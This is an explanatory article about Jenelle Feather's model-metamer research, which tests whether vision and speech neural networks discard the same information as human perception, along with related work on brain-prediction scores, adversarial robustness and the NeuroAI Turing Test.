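# Jenelle Feather on model metamers and whether neural networks perceive as people do

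## The claim that networks resemble human perception, and Feather's argument

Deep neural networks are computer programs built from many layers of simple units, whose connection strengths come from training on examples. For more than a decade they have been the best machine systems for naming the object in a photograph or the word in a recording. Neuroscientists also use them as models of how human eyes, ears and brains do the same jobs. Jenelle Feather, a computational neuroscientist, studies how good these models are. Her main tool is the model metamer, a synthetic image or sound that produces almost the same activity inside a network as a natural one does. If people cannot recognize the synthetic version, then the network responds almost identically to things that people perceive as different, and it falls short as a model of human perception however well it does on other tests.

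Feather finished her doctorate at MIT in 2022, in Josh McDermott's Laboratory for Computational Audition, and then became a research fellow at the Flatiron Institute, according to the Simons Foundation's *Jenelle Feather, Ph.D*. Since 2025 she has led the Laboratory for Computational Perception at Carnegie Mellon University (The Transmitter's *Jenelle Feather* gives the dates). In a 2026 interview with Carnegie Mellon, she described the metamer work as a way to see whether the "types of information thrown away by our models are also thrown away by humans". She also said that with a good enough model of healthy hearing, researchers could simulate a hearing loss and design a hearing aid or cochlear implant that brings the neural code closer to normal. If the model discarded the wrong parts of a sound, the resulting device would presumably fail to preserve what the listener needs.

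### Three things "it perceives as we do" can mean

The most modest version of the claim is that networks and people give similar answers when presented with the same photographs or recordings. This has good support. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) list networks for recognizing objects, recognizing speech, locating sounds and judging pitch that all resemble people in traditional perception experiments, often quantitatively, as long as the stimuli are natural or close to it.

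A stronger claim is that networks resemble the brain. To test this, researchers present the same stimuli to a network and to a person in a scanner (or a monkey with electrodes in its visual cortex). They fit a linear mapping from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce) to the recorded brain responses, then compute a brain-prediction score from how well the mapping predicts responses to stimuli not used in the fitting. For a time these scores rose as networks got better at their tasks, which raised hopes that progress in AI would also produce better models of vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that across three benchmarks this relation has since flattened and in some cases reversed.

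The strongest claim of resemblance is that networks and people ignore the same differences between inputs. Any system that recognizes dogs has to disregard a great deal, such as the color of the fur and the angle of the light. This is called invariance, meaning that the internal response stays the same when the input changes. Feather told MIT News, in *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do* (2023), that researchers have classically thought of sensory systems as building up invariances to all the ways in which examples of one thing can differ. A network trained to recognize dogs must acquire some invariances too, and Feather tests whether they are the same as people's.

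### Metamers, from colored lights to a two-pixel network

The idea of a metamer comes from the study of color. Physically, a light is an amount of energy at each wavelength. Visible light runs from about 400 to 700 nanometers, so recording it every 5 nanometers takes 61 numbers, according to the *Conceptual Introduction* to plenoptic, a software library for synthesizing stimuli. But most people have only three types of cone, the receptor cells behind color vision, and each type adds up energy over a broad band of wavelengths, which reduces the 61 numbers to three.

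Feather (2020), in the talk *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, writes the cones' responses to light as *r* = *Bx*, where *x* is the light, described by 61 numbers, *B* holds the sensitivities of the cones and *r* is their three responses. Two lights with different *x* but the same *r* look the same color. They are metamers, which are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in a given system. With 61 numbers and three constraints, there are 58 independent ways to alter a light without changing the cones' responses, provided the energy stays above zero at every wavelength. Color screens work because of this. A screen can show the color of a lemon with a mixture of red, green and blue that has the same effect on the eye, without reproducing the lemon's spectrum.

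Whether two stimuli are metamers depends on the system perceiving them. Some pairs of lights look the same to people with only two working cone types but different to everybody else. This example illustrates most of Feather's reasoning. Suppose a scientist proposed that human color vision relies on two cone types. One could calculate a pair of lights that the two-cone model cannot tell apart and show them to volunteers. Most volunteers would see two colors, showing that the model is wrong because it discards information that most eyes keep. Nineteenth-century scientists worked in the other direction, using color matches to infer that the eye has three kinds of bright-light detector, as MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Differences between deep neural networks and human perception* (2019) recounts.

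Networks also have metamers. A simple example is a network that takes a two-pixel image and only adds the pixels' brightness values. The images (2, 8) and (5, 5) both give 10, so they are metamers for this network, as are all other pairs that sum to 10. The network is invariant to moving brightness from one pixel to the other. People are not invariant to this change, because they see (5, 5) as an even gray patch and (2, 8) as a dark half and a light half with an edge between them.

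To find metamers for a real network, Feather and her colleagues take a natural image or sound, the reference stimulus, and have a computer adjust random noise until it produces nearly the same activations in the network as the reference does. The adjusted noise is a metamer of the reference, just as (2, 8) is a metamer of (5, 5).

### Why matching answers and matching brain data leave the question open

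The two-pixel network also shows how a system could do perfectly on the easier comparisons and still discard information that people use. Suppose that in nature both pixels always have the same brightness, so that photographs look like (1, 1), (5, 5) or (9, 9). Suppose also that people call a picture bright when the left pixel is above 4, while the network labels it bright when the sum is above 8. They agree on every photograph, but they disagree on (2, 8), which the network labels bright because the sum is 10 and people do not because the left pixel is only 2.

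The example can also include a brain cell that fires in proportion to the left pixel alone. In any photograph the left pixel is half the sum, so a linear mapping with a weight of one half predicts the cell's response without error, and the network gets a perfect brain-prediction score. For (2, 8), the same mapping predicts a response of 5, but the cell's actual response is 2.

This example is rigged, but the same thing can happen with real networks. Feather and colleagues point out that current networks have so many adjustable parameters that training picks out one of many functions consistent with the data, so different systems can agree on natural signals and differ on others. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) add that different internal processes can produce identical behavior, which is why they want tests to examine a system's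 internal processes as well.

Brain prediction is better evidence than matching answers because it tests a network's internal activity. Its weakness is that the score depends on the choice of stimuli. If a network treats two images as the same but the brain distinguishes them, the score drops only when the test set contains images that reveal the difference, and ordinary photographs may not. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a case in monkeys where leading models seemed to predict neural activity equally well until researchers used them to synthesize images meant to control a neuron's firing.

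### The argument in terms of four sets

The 2023 paper explains its reasoning with four sets of stimuli, all defined relative to one reference, such as a photograph of a bear.

| | Same category as the reference | Same response as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| People | Every image that people would call a bear | Every image that people could not tell apart from the photograph |
| Network | Every image that the network labels "bear" | Every image that produces the same activations at a chosen stage |

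A stage here is a layer or block of the network, and late stages lie close to its output. In each row the right-hand set sits inside the left-hand one. Someone who cannot tell an image from the bear photograph will call it a bear, and a network whose activations match at some stage will compute the same label from them. (A network that does no labeling still has metamers, so the method applies to it as well.)

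Feather asks whether people would recognize all of the network's metamers of a bear photograph as bears. If a stage of the network captures the representation people use to recognize objects, then two images represented identically at that stage are also identical in the human representation, or at least in the part that determines their answer. People should therefore give both images the same label, and a metamer of a bear photograph should look to them like a bear. If they see static instead, the network has discarded some difference that matters to human recognition, and that stage does not capture the representation people use.

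Strictly, one clear failure is enough to refute the claim. But people also make mistakes on ordinary photographs, so Feather and her colleagues measure human recognizability, the share of a network's metamers that people put in the same category as the reference. They compare it with how well people categorize the natural originals.

It would be nice to run the comparison in reverse, by generating human metamers and feeding them to the network. Nobody can yet do that in general, because making metamers requires access to a system's parameters and responses. Researchers have this access at every stage of a network, but not for brains.

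That access is useful because each stage of a feedforward network receives only the output of the stage before. If two inputs produce the same output at stage three, stage four receives the same input for both and cannot recover the difference. Invariance can therefore grow or stay the same from one stage to the next, but it cannot shrink. Suppose the two-pixel network had a second stage that outputs only whether the sum exceeds 8. The images (2, 8) and (5, 5) would still be metamers, and (9, 9), which the first stage distinguished from them by its sum of 18, would now be a metamer of both.

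The stage at which people stop recognizing the metamers thus suggests where the network diverges from human perception. In networks where some signals skip a stage, a difference lost on one path may survive on another, so Feather and colleagues made metamers only at points where all the paths had rejoined.

### Why the test asks for recognition

Classical work on color asked whether two lights looked identical. Feather uses a less strict test because most of the networks in question learn a single task, whereas a person comparing two sounds can use any difference between them, including differences unrelated to the words. A network trained to recognize words should discard information about who is speaking. If it does, two different voices saying "bird" could be metamers for it. Any listener would hear that the voices differ, so the network would fail the classical test even though it had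 the right invariance for its task.

The listener's task is to say which word the clip contains. If the network has captured the human invariances for word recognition, listeners should hear the same word in the metamer and the original, whatever else differs between them. This test is more lenient than the classical one. A network that fails it also fails the classical test, because a listener who cannot make out the word in the metamer can tell the metamer from the clean recording.

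### What a pass or a failure establishes

Passing is a necessary but rather weak condition for a network to share human invariances. Feather and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that copies its input. The only image that produces the same response as the bear photograph is the photograph itself, which people recognize, so the model passes. But it explains nothing about perception, because it has no invariances and cannot tell one kind of object from another.

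Early stages of real networks can pass in much the same trivial way, because they discard so little information that their metamers closely resemble the originals. A pass is more impressive when the metamer looks plainly different from the reference and people still recognize it. Even then, the network may lack other invariances that people have. In her 2020 talk, Feather wrote only that matching human responses mean the invariances "may be shared".

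A failure is more informative, but it also has limits. It rules out the network as a description of the human recognition under test. It shows that the representation at that stage is not sufficient for the task, but the brain may still have that representation. For example, there is considerable evidence that human hearing uses averages of sound features over time, and these plausibly explain why two swarms of insects can sound the same. Yet speech metamers made by matching such averages are not recognizable as words. Similarly, the brain may well compute a sum like the one in the two-pixel network, but people must also use other information to see an edge.

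All of this concerns seeing and hearing, mostly recognizing the object in a picture or the word in a clip. In their 2025 paper, Feather and colleagues discuss models of intelligence more broadly. They use the brain as the reference point because it is the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts, and they ask that a model differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. They cite metamer results as one of several cases in which models fall short of human behavior, but do not use them to decide whether machines think or understand. Drawing a conclusion about minds in general from an unrecognizable bear would require a further premise that should not be credited to Feather.

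## How model metamers are made and whether people recognize them

### From noise to a match

To make a metamer of a bear photograph, the researchers first record the photograph's activations at one chosen stage, a long list of numbers that can go by the name *A*. They do the same for an image of random noise, which gives *A*′. The mismatch between them is

‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖

where the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector (square each number, add up the squares and take the square root). Identical activations give a mismatch of 0. An image that left every unit silent would give a mismatch of 1.

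A computer then reduces the mismatch by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks. Training adjusts a network's connection strengths to reduce its error, but here the strengths stay fixed and the computer adjusts the input. At each step it calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would bring *A*′ closer to *A*, then shifts all the pixels slightly in the directions that do.

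The two-pixel network shows why the result need not look like the reference. Let the reference be (2, 8), so that *A* is 10, and let the noise be (5, 4), so that *A*′ is 9 and the mismatch is 0.1. Brightening either pixel raises the sum by the same amount, so gradient descent brightens both equally. It stops at (5.5, 4.5), where the mismatch is 0, even though the pixels are still far from 2 and 8. Similarly, in a real network, the optimization adjusts whatever affects the chosen stage and leaves the rest roughly as it was in the noise.

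For their 2023 paper, Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 steps for each metamer. They capped the overall size of each step at 1 to begin with and halved the cap every 3,000 steps, down to 1/128, which allowed coarse changes at first and only fine ones by the end. They started from faint white noise, so the first image was nearly uniform gray and the first sound was nearly silent. They chose noise so that the search would not begin nearer to one kind of object than another.

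Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. When such a unit is at zero, a small change to the input usually leaves it there, so the gradient doesn't show how to activate it. A noise image leaves many units at zero. To get around this, the researchers computed the gradient at the matched stage as if these units also passed on negative numbers, without changing their actual outputs. When Feather introduced the method in 2019, this change substantially improved the match at some layers of two audio networks.

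### Which metamers count

Gradient descent gets close to the reference's activations but never matches them exactly, so the researchers set two criteria for a good enough match. A metamer had to meet both before any participant saw or heard it.

The first compares the match with what chance would produce. Any two photographs may give somewhat similar activations, and how similar depends on the network and the stage, so a fixed cutoff would be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Feather and colleagues therefore drew a million random pairs of images or sounds from the training data and measured how well each pair's activations agreed. A metamer's agreement with its reference had to lie outside this whole distribution on three measures: two kinds of correlation, and a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared size of the activations divided by the squared size of the error, in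 decibels. (A mismatch of 0.1 corresponds to 20 decibels.) Correlations for accepted metamers were typically close to 1.

The second criterion is that the network must give the metamer the same label as the reference. Some networks did not assign labels, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of them. Very few stimuli that passed the first criterion failed the second.

### One photograph, from reference to answer

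Suppose the bear photograph is one of the 400 natural images in the experiment, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle, clock and oven. The researchers crop it to a square, rescale it and pass it through a network such as ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They record the activations at a late stage, then start from gray noise and run the 24,000 steps. The finished image passes both criteria, so the network labels it a bear, but to a person it looks like static.

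A participant at home, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, sees a cross in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds. The metamer replaces it for another 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that cuts short further processing of the image. The participant then clicks on one of 16 icons in a grid, and the correct one is the bear. Someone who saw only static and guessed would be right 6.25% of the time.

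Each participant saw only one version of each of the 400 images, either the original or one of its metamers, so nobody could recognize a metamer by remembering the original photograph. Sixteen additional trials showed one of the icons, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed more than one of these. Participants also had to get at least 7 of 12 right in a practice round that mixed natural images and metamers. Of the 417 people who began, 270 were included in the analysis, across 12 image experiments with about 20 people in each. A pilot study had suggested that 18 people per experiment would be enough to detect the smallest effect of interest with 95% probability.

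The hearing experiments were similar. Participants listened to a two-second clip of speech and typed the word they heard in the middle, choosing from 793 words, so a guess would be right about 0.13% of the time. There were 400 clips, each with a different target word. After a headphone check and similar screening, 120 people remained across six experiments. The crowdsourced participants recognized natural stimuli about as well as people in the laboratory, who had correctly named 89% of the images and 86% of the words in earlier tests. Poor equipment or inattention therefore cannot explain much of a fall to near chance.

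### The first results, in 2019

Feather and three colleagues at MIT first ran the test for a 2019 conference paper. They used three image networks and five versions of an audio network, with 16 participants in each experiment. People recognized metamers from the early layers of the image networks well, but could not recognize those from the final layers of any of them. The same pattern held for speech metamers from the audio network.

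The 2019 paper also compared trained networks with an untrained one that had random connection strengths. The untrained network's speech metamers stayed recognizable through all its convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole input) and became unrecognizable only at the layer above them. Learning the task therefore seems to add invariances, some of which people lack. Passing a sound through many layers does not alone explain why people fail to recognize the trained networks' metamers.

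The training task also affected how recognizable the metamers were. When the researchers trained the same design to identify background sounds instead of words, its speech metamers became unrecognizable at an earlier layer. This is to be expected, since identifying traffic or music does not require the details of speech. Metamers from a version trained on both tasks were no less recognizable than those from the version trained on words alone. In all three versions, however, people could not recognize metamers from the deepest layers.

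### Ten vision networks and two speech networks

The 2023 paper extended the test to networks that scientists were using as models of the visual system. Feather and colleagues began with five standard networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. Four of the five ranked between 1st and 11th on a leading brain-prediction benchmark at the time. They later added five networks trained on much larger datasets.

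For all ten networks, human recognition of the metamers declined from stage to stage and was near chance at the latest ones, while the networks labeled the metamers as accurately as the natural images. The acceptance criteria guarantee the networks' accuracy, so the finding is the decline in human recognition. People's wrong answers at late stages also had no reliable pattern. If a late-stage metamer of a bear had looked to most people like a dog, their answers would have clustered on the dog icon, so apparently it looked like nothing in particular. "They're really not recognizable at all by humans," Feather said in an article carried by Neuroscience News.

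Poor optimization is unlikely to explain why people failed to recognize some metamers. The activations generally matched well, and small differences in how well they matched did not predict which metamers people would recognize.

The two speech networks started with a cochleagram, a fixed simulation of the inner ear that shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The cochleagram fed into a network trained to recognize words, which followed the ResNet50 design in one case and had nine stages in the other. In both cases, human recognition dropped sharply for metamers from late stages, which sound like noise. Starting with a realistic simulation of the ear evidently did not prevent the later stages from learning invariances that listeners lack.

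### Two explanations that did not hold up

Training on labels is an obvious possible cause. Children learn to see without anyone naming a million photographs for them, and a network trained that way may pick up shortcuts that an animal would not. In self-supervised training, which doesn't use labels, a network sees several altered versions of an image, such as different crops, and learns to represent them similarly to each other but differently from other images. Feather and colleagues compared four self-supervised networks with label-trained networks of the same design.

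People recognized metamers from the self-supervised networks somewhat more often at some intermediate stages, but recognition was low in absolute terms and approached chance at the end of the network. This failure is fairly informative because self-supervised networks are trained directly to ignore changes the designers chose, such as cropping, yet they also learned to ignore many changes the designers did not choose.

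Reliance on texture is another possible reason that people can't recognize the metamers. Image networks tend to rely on surface texture where people rely on shape, so they may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Researchers can reduce this bias by training networks on images repainted in various artistic styles, which makes texture a poor guide to the category. Two networks trained this way relied on shape more as people do, but their metamers were as unrecognizable as those of the ordinary versions. A network can therefore become more like people in one known respect without its other invariances changing.

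The problem also predates deep learning. Two classical models of the senses, one for vision and one for sound, gave analogous results.

### What helped

The largest improvements came from adversarial training. A change too small for people to notice can make an ordinary network mislabel an image of a bear. Adversarial training looks for such a change at each training step, adds it to the image and trains the network to label the altered image correctly. In one version, no pixel could change by more than 4/255 of the brightness range.

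It was not clear in advance that adversarial training would make metamers more recognizable to people. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences that people also ignore. Metamers reveal the opposite fault, in which the network ignores differences that people notice, and fixing the first fault does not necessarily fix the second.

People recognized the metamers of all five adversarially trained vision networks significantly better than those of the standard networks. Training on random image changes of the same size did not bring the same benefit, so the improvement depends on choosing changes that would mislead the network.

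In hearing networks, the changes can be made to the sound wave itself or to the cochleagram computed from it. Training with changes to the sound wave made metamers more recognizable in four of five networks, with no significant improvement in the fifth. For both network designs, training with changes to the cochleagram worked better than either ordinary training or training with changes to the sound wave. Again, random changes did not have this effect. It is uncertain why changing the cochleagram works better, but the result suggests that altering an intermediate representation can sometimes help more than altering the input. Redesigning the networks' downsampling also made metamers from intermediate stages more recognizable.

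Even with these changes, people recognized late-stage metamers from every network that Feather and colleagues tested less well than natural images or sounds. The scores for the improved vision networks may overstate how recognizable their metamers are, because with only 16 options a participant can often pick the right icon from a badly distorted image. For example, someone who sees a vague brown shape with four legs can rule out the airplane, the clock and the bottle.

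### Would another network recognize them?

The results so far could mean that networks share a way of perceiving that differs from the human way, or that each network has peculiarities of its own. Researchers can test this by showing one network's metamers to another. The second network should recognize them if the two share a way of perceiving, because it would ignore the same things, but it should do as badly as people if each network has its own peculiarities.

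Feather tried this in 2019 with the three image networks, and each network's metamers stopped working for the others at roughly the layer where people stopped recognizing them. Metamers from late layers generally failed even for a second copy of the same network, which had the same design and training images but started training from different random connection strengths. No design or training choice explains the difference between the copies, so at least some of these invariances are accidents of training.

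The 2023 paper did the same on a larger scale. Feather and colleagues took each network in turn, gave its metamers to all the others and averaged their accuracy. Other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet50, and the self-supervised networks' metamers fared similarly. The researchers then compared these averages with human accuracy, over 219 stages of vision networks and 144 stages of audio networks. The correlation was strong in both cases: where other networks failed, people tended to fail too. (Each point in this comparison is an average over many metamers from one stage, so it does not establish that people and networks stumble over the same individual images.)

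Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the gap between networks and people consists of idiosyncratic invariances, which one network has but people and other networks do not. This is evidence against a common machine perception, at least among these networks. It also helps explain the benefit of adversarial training, which made networks' metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognize. If the training had only replaced some idiosyncratic invariances with others, the new metamers should have been just as hard for other networks to recognize, so it more likely removed some of those invariances.

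Metamers from the standard audio network carried over to other networks better than those from the standard vision network did, probably because all the audio networks begin with the same simulated ear and so share its invariances. Feather's 2019 experiments support this explanation. When the researchers optimized the cochleagram directly, bypassing the simulated ear, a second copy of the network recognized the metamers less well.

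Developers could screen new networks by showing their metamers to thirty other networks, whose average accuracy predicts people's. This takes little effort, and developers could then run experiments with people, which are slow and cost money, only on the promising networks.

### How old the networks are, and newer tests

The networks in these experiments are old by the standards of the field. The designs of the first five vision networks were published between 2012 and 2018. The five trained on larger datasets come from papers published between 2019 and 2022. They include vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and a network from CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 system for matching images with text. The self-supervised networks date from 2020 to 2022. The human results therefore cover early vision-language training but not the much larger systems that came afterward. No published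 experiment seems to cover those systems, and outsiders could not easily run one on a commercial system because they lack the necessary access.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the experiment more recently, in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They made metamers from a single convolutional network and from a single vision transformer, at points 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each, and found that late-stage metamers from single networks were still unrecognizable. Metamers matched to several networks at once scored better in some cases. But they measured recognizability with about 25 other networks and image-quality measures instead of human participants. This is a reasonable stand-in given the correlation from 2023, though nobody has checked that the correlation holds for metamers made with the new method.

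Other recent work uses the term "metamer" for different purposes. *MAME* (2025) describes a method that uses people's responses to search directly for human metamers, which might eventually make the reverse comparison possible. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) presents an image generator designed to produce scenes that people would take to be the same. Neither paper repeats Feather's test on newer networks.

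In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extended the method from vision and hearing to networks that process items and the links between them. Across six network designs and five datasets, they could replace the items' features with very different ones (cosine similarities to the originals ran from about 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 means the same direction) while the networks kept between 82% and nearly 100% of their predicted labels. Adversarial training again reduced the excess invariance without removing it. Even small changes to the links altered the activations considerably, and Xu and colleagues found no metamers made by changing links. No people took part, and they probably could not have, since an item's features are a list of numbers with no appearance to recognize. The study therefore supports the claim that trained networks discard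 more than one might expect, but it provides little evidence about human perception.

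## What brain-prediction and robustness scores leave out

People could not recognize late-stage metamers from the five standard vision networks, which ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a leading brain-prediction benchmark, so rank made little difference. But five networks are too few to show whether brain prediction and recognizability are related in general, so in their 2023 paper Feather and colleagues scored 26 vision networks and 17 audio networks on several standard tests and checked whether the networks with better scores also had more recognizable metamers.

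### How a brain-prediction score is computed

Suppose researchers have measured how strongly one monkey neuron fires in response to each of 1,000 photographs, and have recorded the activations of perhaps several thousand units at one stage of a network for the same photographs. Using 800 of the photographs, they fit a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum of the activations matches the neuron's firing as closely as possible. Because there are more units than photographs, many sets of weights fit equally well, so researchers either penalize large weights or first compress the activations into fewer numbers. They then use the weights to predict the neuron's firing for the other 200 photographs. The score is the share of the variation in firing that the predictions account for, combined over many neurons and usually adjusted for noise, because a neuron's response varies even when the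 photograph is the same.

For the vision networks, Feather and colleagues took scores from Brain-Score, a public platform that compares networks with recordings from four areas of the visual system. Three of these areas, V1, V2 and V4, process an image earlier than the fourth, the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognizing objects. For each area, they chose the network stage that best predicted it on separate data, then compared that stage's score with how recognizable its metamers were.

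For the audio networks, the researchers predicted brain scans of eight people listening to natural sounds. They used the same procedure, but with a voxel (a small block of brain tissue in the scan) instead of a neuron.

### Good predictions without recognizable metamers

In vision, the correlation between brain score and recognizability was modest for V4 and IT, and it was not significant in any of the four areas after Bonferroni correction. This correction multiplies each P value by the number of tests, because running more tests makes a chance finding more likely. Noise in the data does not explain the weak relation, since the correlation for IT was well below its noise ceiling of 0.92, the highest value that the reliability of the two measures would allow. The brain scores were fairly similar across networks, so they could not account for most of the variation in how recognizable the metamers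 were.

In hearing, the correlation was −0.06 across the whole auditory cortex and 0.58 in the region that responds to speech, where the corrected P value was 0.08 and the ceiling was 0.78. The speech result is best treated as inconclusive. Its uncorrected P value must have been around 0.02, and one would expect a relation in speech areas because the listeners' task was to recognize words. But 17 networks, all variants of two designs, are a small sample, and even a true correlation of 0.58 would leave about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

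The mismatch arises partly because the fitted mapping is so flexible. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that two models can make identical predictions while encoding the information in different formats, because the regression draws on many units. When the researchers limited how many units the regression could use for each neuron, a random network predicted V1 less accurately than a trained one, and the gap narrowed only when the regression could use hundreds of units.

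This can't be the whole explanation, because Feather and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated the audio comparison with representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitting. This method measures how much the network's responses to each pair of sounds differ, does the same for the brain's responses, and compares the two sets of differences. The fitted comparison and this one both use natural sounds, so both can miss a network's wrong invariances.

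### Robust networks

Adversarial robustness seems to be a better guide. Feather and colleagues measured it as accuracy on images altered by two kinds of attack, relative to accuracy on the unaltered images. It had a correlation of 0.73 with metamer recognizability across the 26 vision networks, and a similar measure had a correlation of 0.63 across the 17 audio networks.

Most of the correlation between robustness and metamer recognizability comes from a difference between two groups of networks. Adversarially trained networks are more robust than the others and also have more recognizable metamers, so a line fitted to both groups slopes upward even if robustness makes no difference within either. Feather and colleagues tested this on 25 adversarially trained vision networks from a well-known robustness evaluation. These varied considerably on both measures, but the correlation was only 0.31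 and not significant (P = 0.099). A weak relation may exist, but something else about adversarial training seems to explain most of the improvement in metamer recognizability.

Results from two modified versions of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of deep learning, support the same conclusion. As networks process an image, they shrink it by keeping only some of the values. Any fine detail left in the image at that point turns into false coarse patterns. This effect, called aliasing, also makes striped shirts shimmer on television. LowpassAlexNet smooths away fine detail before shrinking the image. VOneAlexNet instead begins with a block modeled on V1. The block has fixed filters for edges and stripes and adds noise to their responses during training.

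LowpassAlexNet and the network with a front end modeled on the brain were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet. This also held for two other kinds of deceptive image. But the 20 participants recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers much better than the other network's, mainly those from intermediate stages. Robustness alone therefore does not determine how recognizable a network's metamers are.

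A network can be robust without having recognizable metamers, and the reverse is also possible. Robustness tests measure whether a network's label stays the same when an image changes in ways people cannot see, whereas the metamer test measures whether people can recognize images that produce the same activations in the network as the original. If a network produced the same activations and the label "bear" for every input, it would be perfectly robust around a photograph of a bear, but television static would be a metamer of that photograph. If a network copied its input and then applied an erratic classifier, its metamers would be recognizable but it would not be robust.

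Robustness can also mean coping with images unlike those in the training set, such as line drawings, silhouettes and degraded photographs. People handle these images well, and networks improve on them when trained on much more data. Scores on two benchmarks of this kind did not correlate significantly with metamer recognizability (−0.16 and −0.17), even though the comparison included several networks with large training sets.

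### Comparing a model with a second brain

None of this establishes what brain-prediction score would be good enough. In a 2025 position paper, Feather and colleagues proposed a standard called the NeuroAI Turing Test. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine's behavior could pass for a person's. The new version also requires the machine's internal responses to pass for a brain's.

To apply the test, researchers present the same stimuli to the model and to several animals (or people), and choose a measure of the distance between two sets of responses. They compute this distance for every pair of animals, then for the model paired with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances from the animals are not systematically larger than the animals' distances from each other. A complete model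 of a brain has to pass for both behavior and internal responses.

Current networks look better when their scores are compared with how well one animal's neurons predict another's, which is also imperfect. Researchers usually use a ceiling based on how consistently one animal responds to repeats of the same image. On a classic set of recordings from monkey IT, Feather and colleagues found that a network came close to the agreement between animals, and they estimate that networks reach about 90% of that agreement on common vision benchmarks. They conclude that the classic benchmark is nearly saturated and that researchers should choose harder ones. Clear gaps remain for other data, including scans of human auditory cortex and recordings from a frontal area of the monkey brain.

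A network can be almost as close to a monkey's IT as another monkey is, even though networks of this general kind have metamers that look like static. Feather and colleagues take a saturated benchmark as a sign that the data may be too simple to expose the model's faults, not as proof that the model is right. They call for repeated testing with new stimuli and measures, and the metamer test can provide both. But researchers have no way to generate human metamers, so they cannot measure how well people would recognize each other's.

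A mediocre model could also satisfy the pass rule when the recordings come from only a few animals, because a statistical test may miss a difference when there is too little data. Feather and colleagues accept that poor data can make the test lenient. They recommend measuring how agreement between animals changes as researchers record more neurons or show more stimuli, which would help separate real individual differences from a shortage of data.

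### Small changes to one photograph

Stimuli don't have to look strange to reveal differences between networks. In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) compare networks by their responses to tiny changes in a single photograph. Most comparisons use very different photographs, such as a bear, a dog and a clock. Two networks might both represent the bear as close to the dog and far from the clock, yet be sensitive to different small changes in the bear photograph.

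They define a network's sensitivity to a small distortion as, roughly, how far its activations move when the distortion is added to the photograph. If *J* is the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel, the sensitivity to a distortion *ε* is

*d*(*ε*) = ‖*Jε*‖

This assumes the same amount of random noise in every unit. A sensitivity of zero is an invariance on a very small scale. For example, the two-pixel network that adds brightness values has zero sensitivity to brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount.

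To compare networks *A* and *B*, take two distortions, *u* and *v*, and calculate

| log(*d*<sub>A</sub>(*u*) / *d*<sub>A</sub>(*v*)) − log(*d*<sub>B</sub>(*u*) / *d*<sub>B</sub>(*v*)) |

Suppose *u* and *v* move the activations of *A* by 4 and 1, and those of *B* by 10 and 20. The ratios are 4 and 1/2, which differ by a factor of 8, so the distance between the networks is log 8, or about 2.1. *B*'s larger numbers don't affect the distance, because taking ratios cancels the overall scale.

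A computer then searches for the principal distortions, the two distortions that spread a set of networks as far apart as possible on this measure. The method could save a lot of time in experiments with people. An earlier method needed two distortions for every network, or 32 for a set of 16. With principal distortions, researchers could show people one pair, discard the half of the networks that matched people worst, and repeat until one network is left, which would take 8 distortions in total.

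Feather and colleagues tried the method on AlexNet and ResNet50 with 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast parts of a picture, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth parts. The difference persisted in versions trained on images repainted in artistic styles. When the researchers compared the standard networks with adversarially trained versions instead, the main differences depended on training rather than design. The standard networks were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, and the adversarially trained ones to smooth changes in color and to shading around edges. This fits the metamer results for the same two kinds of training.

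Feather and colleagues did not test the distortions on human observers, so the distortions do not show which of these deep networks is closer to human vision. They compared models with human perception only informally, by eye, for four much simpler models of early vision. A separate paper, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), reports that sensitivity to small, targeted changes distinguished brain models with high prediction scores better than the scores themselves did.

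### Using a network to control a neuron

If a network predicts a neuron's responses for the right reasons, researchers should also be able to use it to control the neuron. In monkey experiments that the Kempner Institute reported in October 2026, researchers used each model to produce series of images meant to drive a neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far outside its normal range.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) give figures from an earlier stage of this work in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They fitted a standard ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one to IT recordings, using 800 photographs, and the two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. They then used each network to alter ten photographs in graded steps, and showed the altered versions to the monkey the next day. The correlation between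 intended and actual firing averaged 0.86 for the adversarially trained network and 0.47 for the standard one. In a second monkey the averages were 0.71 and 0.31. They come from only five recording sites per monkey, chosen for their reliability in the first monkey, but the difference is large and it replicated.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version with ten networks and five monkeys. All the networks except AlexNet made similarly accurate predictions for natural images, and the adversarially trained networks again consistently controlled the neurons.

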